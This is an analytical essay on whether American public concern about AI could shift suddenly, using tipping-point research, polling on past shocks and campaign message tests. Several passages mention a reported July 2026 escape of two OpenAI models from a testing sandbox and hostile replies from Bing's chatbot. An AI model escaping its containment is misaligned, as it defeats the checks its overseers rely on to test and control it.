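Estimates from outside this experiment vary even more. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) cites proposed thresholds of 30% to 40% for changing gender conventions in corporate leadership, and observations that minorities as small as 0.3% have triggered changes in language and social behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist but, as Centola and colleagues stress, 25% is not a general law.

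Applying the number to political concern would be an even bigger step. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another and lost money whenever they disagreed. People who disagree about a risk may have strong feelings, different interests and friends who share their view. The experiment also had no rival minority defending the old name, whereas most political campaigns have opponents. A confederate who never wavers is also very different from someone who tells a pollster that they are worried. If a worried quarter of the population were enough, American opinion on AI would have tipped before 2021, when 37% were already more concerned than excited.

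A committed minority may have little effect until it is large enough. Centola told Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* that a group at 24% would see very little effect and couldn't know how close it was. Before that point, it would therefore be most useful to count the people who keep acting on their view despite personal sacrifice, and to track whether their number is growing. Nobody knows how many would be enough for a real political issue.

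### Outside shocks

A focusing event can raise concern without a cascade. The political scientist John Kingdon popularized the term in the 1980s, and Thomas Birkland later defined it more narrowly, as an event that is sudden and fairly rare. It must also cause harm, or reveal the possibility of greater harm, to a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at almost the same time. An earthquake, for example, fits this definition.

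An event seldom changes policy by itself. Kingdon argued that change is most likely when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their influence depended partly on whether organized groups were ready to make use of them.

After a focusing event, a million people can become worried because they all saw the same news, even if they never discuss it. In a cascade, people respond to one another, so the trigger can be trivial or go unnoticed. Timing helps tell the two apart. A focusing event should move many groups at once, soon after a known date, while a cascade should reach some groups well before others.

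An event can also start a cascade, and thresholds can cause events of similar size to have very different effects. In the earlier group with a standard deviation of 12 points, 4% of people act. Suppose an accident briefly raises that to 8%, and people drop out if too few others remain. Participation then falls back to 4%. If the accident raises it to 10% instead, participation grows until everyone has joined.

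People usually can't predict the date of a focusing event, but they can see some of the conditions, such as near misses or proposals that campaigners or officials have ready. If concern jumps right after an accident, the accident is the simplest explanation. A cascade becomes more plausible if concern keeps spreading after the news has faded.

### Why most opinion moves slowly

All these mechanisms can produce sudden change, but most measured opinion doesn't change that way. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined more than 1,000 policy questions that American pollsters had asked repeatedly in the same words since the 1930s. Opinion hadn't changed significantly on more than half of them, and many of the changes they found were small. Opinion on foreign policy was more likely to move abruptly, often in response to events such as wars.

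The stability of public opinion is a strong reason to doubt any particular forecast of a sudden shift. Theories of cascades draw attention to dramatic changes, while the far more numerous issues on which opinion barely moved are little studied. Pollsters also have more reason to repeat a question when they expect the answers to have changed, so opinion as a whole may be even more stable than Page and Shapiro found.

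Their evidence mainly covers which policies people support, though, and other measures can change faster. An issue's salience can jump because it becomes urgent, as the economy did during the financial crisis, even if nobody changes their views on policy. Protests can also grow suddenly because people discover that others agree with them.

Slow change in private views can cause fast change in behaviour. In the group where 4% of people act, lowering the average threshold from 25% to 24% eventually leads everyone to act. A poll with a three-point margin of error would probably miss that change. But such a small change has this effect only because the group was already close to a tipping point, and the record of stable opinion suggests that few issues are that close.

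## Has concern shifted abruptly before, and could it do so for AI?

Public concern has jumped within weeks or months several times, usually after a sudden event that people felt could affect them. Most of these jumps faded within a few years, and some changed people's sense of which problems were urgent much more than they changed people's beliefs. Concern about AI could jump in a similar way because so many people are already uneasy about it, but no AI event so far has resembled the start of the coronavirus pandemic.

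### Five cases

The table shows poll results for five well-known cases. Gallup asked about coronavirus and climate change, CBS News and *The New York Times* about Three Mile Island, Pew about Fukushima, and AP-NORC about abortion.

| Case (US polls) | Answer | Before | After | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus | Most important problem | 13% (March 2020) | 45% (April 2020) | low single digits (late 2022) |
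| Three Mile Island | Approve of building more nuclear plants | 69% (1977) | 46% (April 1979) | 34% (1986, after Chernobyl) |
| Fukushima | Favour more use of nuclear power | 47% (October 2010) | 39% (March 2011) | 44% (March 2012) |
| End of *Roe v. Wade* | Abortion or women's rights is a priority | 2% (2020) | 16% (December 2024) | 4% (December 2025) |
| Climate change | Worry about it a great deal | 26% (2004) | 41% (2007) | 25% (2011), 45% (2017) |

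Coronavirus produced the fastest change in concern. In the first half of February 2020, 36% of Americans told Gallup they were worried that they or a relative would be exposed to the virus. By mid-March, before any state had ordered all its residents to stay at home, the figure was 60%. More than 40 states had issued such orders by early April. The orders were frightening too, so they probably added to the worry that had helped bring them about.

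The alarm soon split along party lines. By July 2020, Pew found that 85% of Democrats but only 46% of Republicans saw the virus as a major threat to public health. Policy also changed faster during the emergency than afterwards. Every US state had begun to reopen by late May 2020, but World Health Organization members didn't adopt an agreement on preparing for future pandemics until May 2025.

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had a longer effect. It released little radiation, but public approval of new plants was 23 points lower just afterwards than in 1977. Some of that fall may have come before the accident, since the two polls were nearly two years apart. Regulators paused new licences and tightened safety rules. However, orders for new reactors had already collapsed in the mid-1970s because of rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand, so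 public fear was only one reason the industry shrank.

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 shows how much the response to one event can vary between countries. American support for expanding nuclear power fell by eight points but recovered most of that within a year. In Japan, WIN-Gallup International, a polling network unrelated to Gallup, found that support for nuclear power fell from 62% to 39%, although the 62% relies on people's memory of their views before the accident. By May 2012 Japan had no reactors running. Two restarted that July but stopped again in September 2013, and the first restart under stricter safety rules came in August 2015. Polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* didn't find a majority in favour of restarts until 2023.

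Germany, thousands of miles from the accident, changed policy within days. The government shut its oldest reactors and suspended a recent decision to keep reactors open for longer. By the end of June, parliament had voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. Most Germans had opposed the extension before the accident, the Green party had campaigned against nuclear power for three decades, and an earlier government had already passed a phase-out law. American regulators, however, approved two new reactors in February 2012. The accident affected policy most where nuclear power already had many opponents and they had a plan.

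In 2022, abortion became a more urgent issue for Americans, though their views on it changed little. That June, the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had guaranteed a right to abortion. An AP-NORC poll in June, after a draft of the decision had leaked, found that 22% named abortion or women's rights as a priority, more than twice the share in December 2021. In Pew's polls, the share who thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases was 61% in March 2022 and 62% in July.

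Much of that urgency lasted two and a half years and then disappeared quickly. AP-NORC found that mentions of abortion or women's rights fell from 16% to 4% during 2025, although the ruling still stood. Respondents were also using their five answers for other subjects. Mentions of the environment fell from 21% to 12% that year, while mentions of personal finances rose from 31% to 43%. In this case a change in policy caused the concern, which then affected further policy. Abortion-rights campaigners won all seven state ballot measures on the subject in 2022 and 2023.

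Concern about climate change has risen and fallen over years, with no lasting jump. Seth Herd, who works on AI safety, points out in *AI scares and changing public beliefs* that about half of the US public became more sceptical of human-caused climate change as the evidence for it grew. Herd cites the political scientist Deborah Guber, whose work traces this split, which the national average doesn't show, along party lines. Major policy can also change without a surge in concern. Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022, when worry was no higher than it had been five years earlier, and cut back many of the law's incentives in 2025.

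### The shocks that changed little

These cases can't show how often shocking events change opinion, because people are more likely to remember the events that did. Suppose five of 100 shocking events change opinion. If people remember those five and five of the other 95, half of the events they remember will have changed opinion, although the true rate is one in 20.

Mass shootings in the United States are a useful check, because they are frequent and pollsters often ask about guns. In July 2012 a gunman killed 12 people in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado. After the shooting, Pew found that 47% of Americans thought controlling gun ownership was more important than protecting gun rights, compared with 45% in April. The difference was within the margin of error.

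Five months later, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. This time opinion did move. Support for stricter gun laws was 58% in Gallup's poll that month, up from 43% in October 2011, but by October 2013 it had fallen to 49%. A bill to extend background checks failed in the Senate, though several states passed stricter laws. The response to Aurora was therefore a poor guide to the response to Sandy Hook, and polling in the week after Sandy Hook could not have shown that much of the increase would fade within a year.

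### The coronavirus analogy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared warning people about AI with "yelling about covid in Feb 2020" in his essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (For Our Posterity). He remembers despairing that nobody seemed to care, but within a couple of weeks the country went from dismissing the virus to locking down. The response was late and imperfect, but far more intense than he and others had expected. He is fairly optimistic about AI partly because he expects society to react strongly to its dangers too.

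Herd extends the analogy, arguing that polls about today's AI are a poor guide to how people would react to a much more capable system, because most people have never pictured one. They think of a chatbot that waits for a question. A system that pursued its own goals for weeks might strike them as a new and possibly dangerous kind of being. Concern could spread from only a few alarmed people if they pressed their friends to take the danger seriously, as people did in early 2020.

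The argument is right that the polls have a weakness. Someone who answers a question about "AI in daily life" may be thinking of a search engine, and their answer is poor evidence of how they would feel about a machine that could outwit them. But this weakness only makes the reaction to more capable AI harder to predict. It isn't evidence that people would be alarmed.

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Herd bases the comparison on polls. In polls from early February 2020, more than a third of Americans were already worried about coronavirus, so the country was less indifferent than Aschenbrenner remembers. Similarly, about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, but hardly any name it as the top problem. If concern about AI followed the same path as concern about coronavirus, the main change would be in how urgent people thought AI was.

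The pandemic also differed from AI in large ways. Americans could watch hospitals in Italy fill up a few weeks before their own did. They saw new case counts every day, knew they could catch the virus themselves, and could reduce their risk by staying at home. AI has no daily count of victims, and no country is a few weeks ahead to show others what is coming. People who become frightened of AI have no similarly obvious way to protect themselves.

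In *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, Herd hoped that frightening behaviour by AI systems would make people take the risks more seriously. Two incidents have partly tested this. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Herd's example, gave hostile replies that caused a burst of news stories. Gary Marcus became more worried about the dangers afterwards, partly because companies were releasing such products so hastily. In July 2026, two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing software. Fortune (2026) reports that the employees' open letter that month followed this escape, and that OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders signed it.

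An AI system breaking out of its enclosure is close to what Herd expected to alarm people, yet AI still came last among the reasons for people's votes in Cygnal's November poll. This is evidence against the idea that any vivid incident is enough to raise concern. It is weaker evidence that people wouldn't react to something worse, because many voters may never have heard of the escape, and it didn't affect their lives.

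### Why AI might not follow the same path

Many of AI's harms are spread out and hard to trace, unlike a nuclear accident, which has a date, a place and an obvious cause. A graduate who gets no reply to 50 job applications can't tell whether the employers used AI instead, cut their budgets or preferred other candidates. Thousands of people could be in the same position without knowing what they had in common.

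People also disagree about the warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Fortune. The AI researcher Andrew Ng rejects such claims. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng argues that fear of job losses is also overblown, because companies that hired too many people during the pandemic now blame AI for layoffs. He fears a repeat of what happened with nuclear power. Exaggerated fear held back nuclear plants, he says, and pollution from other fuels caused millions of early deaths.

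Concern could still rise suddenly despite such disputes, but they make it more likely that the rise would divide people. Each side could interpret the same accident to fit what it already believed, as happened with climate change and, within months, with coronavirus. When Herd wrote about AI scares, opinion on AI didn't follow party lines. By 2026, Democrats were seven percentage points more likely than Republicans to be mainly concerned about AI, a small gap compared with the one over coronavirus.

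People may also get used to AI. It improves through frequent releases, each only a little better than the last, so there may never be a day when it seems to have become dangerous. Chatbot use rose by half in two years while concern stayed flat, as one would expect if familiarity were offsetting any new worries. Other explanations fit equally well, because the polls don't follow the same people from before they start using AI.

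Telling people that powerful AI is close doesn't seem to alarm them much. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who showed people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Those who saw earlier dates were slightly more worried, but their views on government safety nets didn't change significantly. A forecast is much less vivid than an event, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to warnings than of how they would respond to accidents. It suggests that even a correct and widely reported forecast of exponential growth might have little effect on concern.

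A jump in concern could even speed up AI development. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans feared that they had fallen behind. Within a year, Congress passed a law to fund more science education. If the next shock were a Chinese AI system that outperformed every American one, the public might demand faster development. Polls that ask only how worried people are would record the rise in concern, but they wouldn't show what people want done about it.

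### Which warnings move people to act

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about everyday harms or catastrophe. The British research group Social Change Lab planned experiments on the question in Britain and the United States. Its March 2026 trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. The group had registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

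Messages about environmental harm scored highest on the trial's index of willingness to act, at 100. Those about job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The index compares messages and doesn't measure the percentage of people who would act. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were more willing to act on harms that were happening now or that affected others they felt responsible for.

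An American test gave a similar result for extinction but a different one for jobs. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* asked 1,063 people to pick the most and least compelling messages in sets of four, drawn from a pool of 18. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. People in the study's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That could explain why job losses came top when people judged messages but only in the middle when Social Change Lab measured willingness to act. The two tests also took place in different countries.

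Search data support the same conclusion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 after news stories about young people who had killed themselves following long conversations with chatbots. The paper was written by people who want to mobilize the public, so they have a stake in finding out which messages work. Ng objects to this kind of research. He describes a British study with much the same findings as Social Change Lab's, and argues that groups that survey the public to find whatever turns people against AI are producing propaganda.

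However, texts about existential threats did increase fear of them in experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, according to a University of Zurich summary. The texts didn't displace concern about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses, which still worried participants more, so campaigners may be able to raise both. The consultancy Engagious, which tested messages in August 2026, recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving to the OpenAI sandbox escape, and only then to catastrophe. It found that this order worked with both men and women, and across political lines.

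A remote danger can also become concrete. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* discusses *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected opinion. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. There are no such images yet of people losing control of AI.

That is also why these experiments can't rule out a sudden shift. They measure how reading a few paragraphs affects people's views on an ordinary day. A test in 2019 might well have found that a pandemic was a poor subject for a campaign because it seemed remote, abstract and hard to get angry about. The results are a good guide to which warnings raise support now, but not to how people would react if one came true.

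### Which conditions exist now

| Condition | Late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread unease | Present | About half of Americans are more concerned than excited |
| Insiders who warn publicly | Present | More than 1,100 employees signed the July letter |
| Proposals ready for use | Present | Government testing, incident reports and an off switch, all in Engagious' message test |
| Organized groups | Partly present | Strong against local data centres, weak on catastrophic risk |
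| A sudden, widespread harm that most people blame on AI | Absent | The sandbox escape didn't affect most people's lives |
| Agreement among experts | Absent | Hubinger and Ng disagree about both the danger and the remedy |
| Room on the public agenda | Mostly absent | The economy and politics dominate people's answers |
| Worry that people hide | Unmeasured | Would need list experiments |
| Willingness to act if others do | Unmeasured | Would need surveys of thresholds |

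Of these conditions, organization has changed the most. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), a member of Social Change Lab described resistance to AI as scattered and local, without a movement like the one on climate to unite it. Opposition to data centres has since become a national issue, but PauseAI, which campaigns on the risk of extinction, drew only about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Many groups would be ready to respond if an accident pushed up electricity bills, but far fewer would be ready for one that involved loss of control over an AI system, although some of the data-centre groups might take up the cause.

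A triggering event matters most for an abrupt shift in concern, and AI has not had one. Unease, insiders and proposals were all in place by the summer of 2026, but AI still hardly registered as a voting issue that autumn. If a serious accident did occur, the earlier cases suggest that the share of people who call AI an urgent problem could rise by tens of percentage points within weeks, and that much of the rise would fade within a few years, perhaps sooner if another crisis followed. Gallup asks about the most important problem often enough to catch such a jump, but Pew's yearly question on concern about AI could miss part of it.
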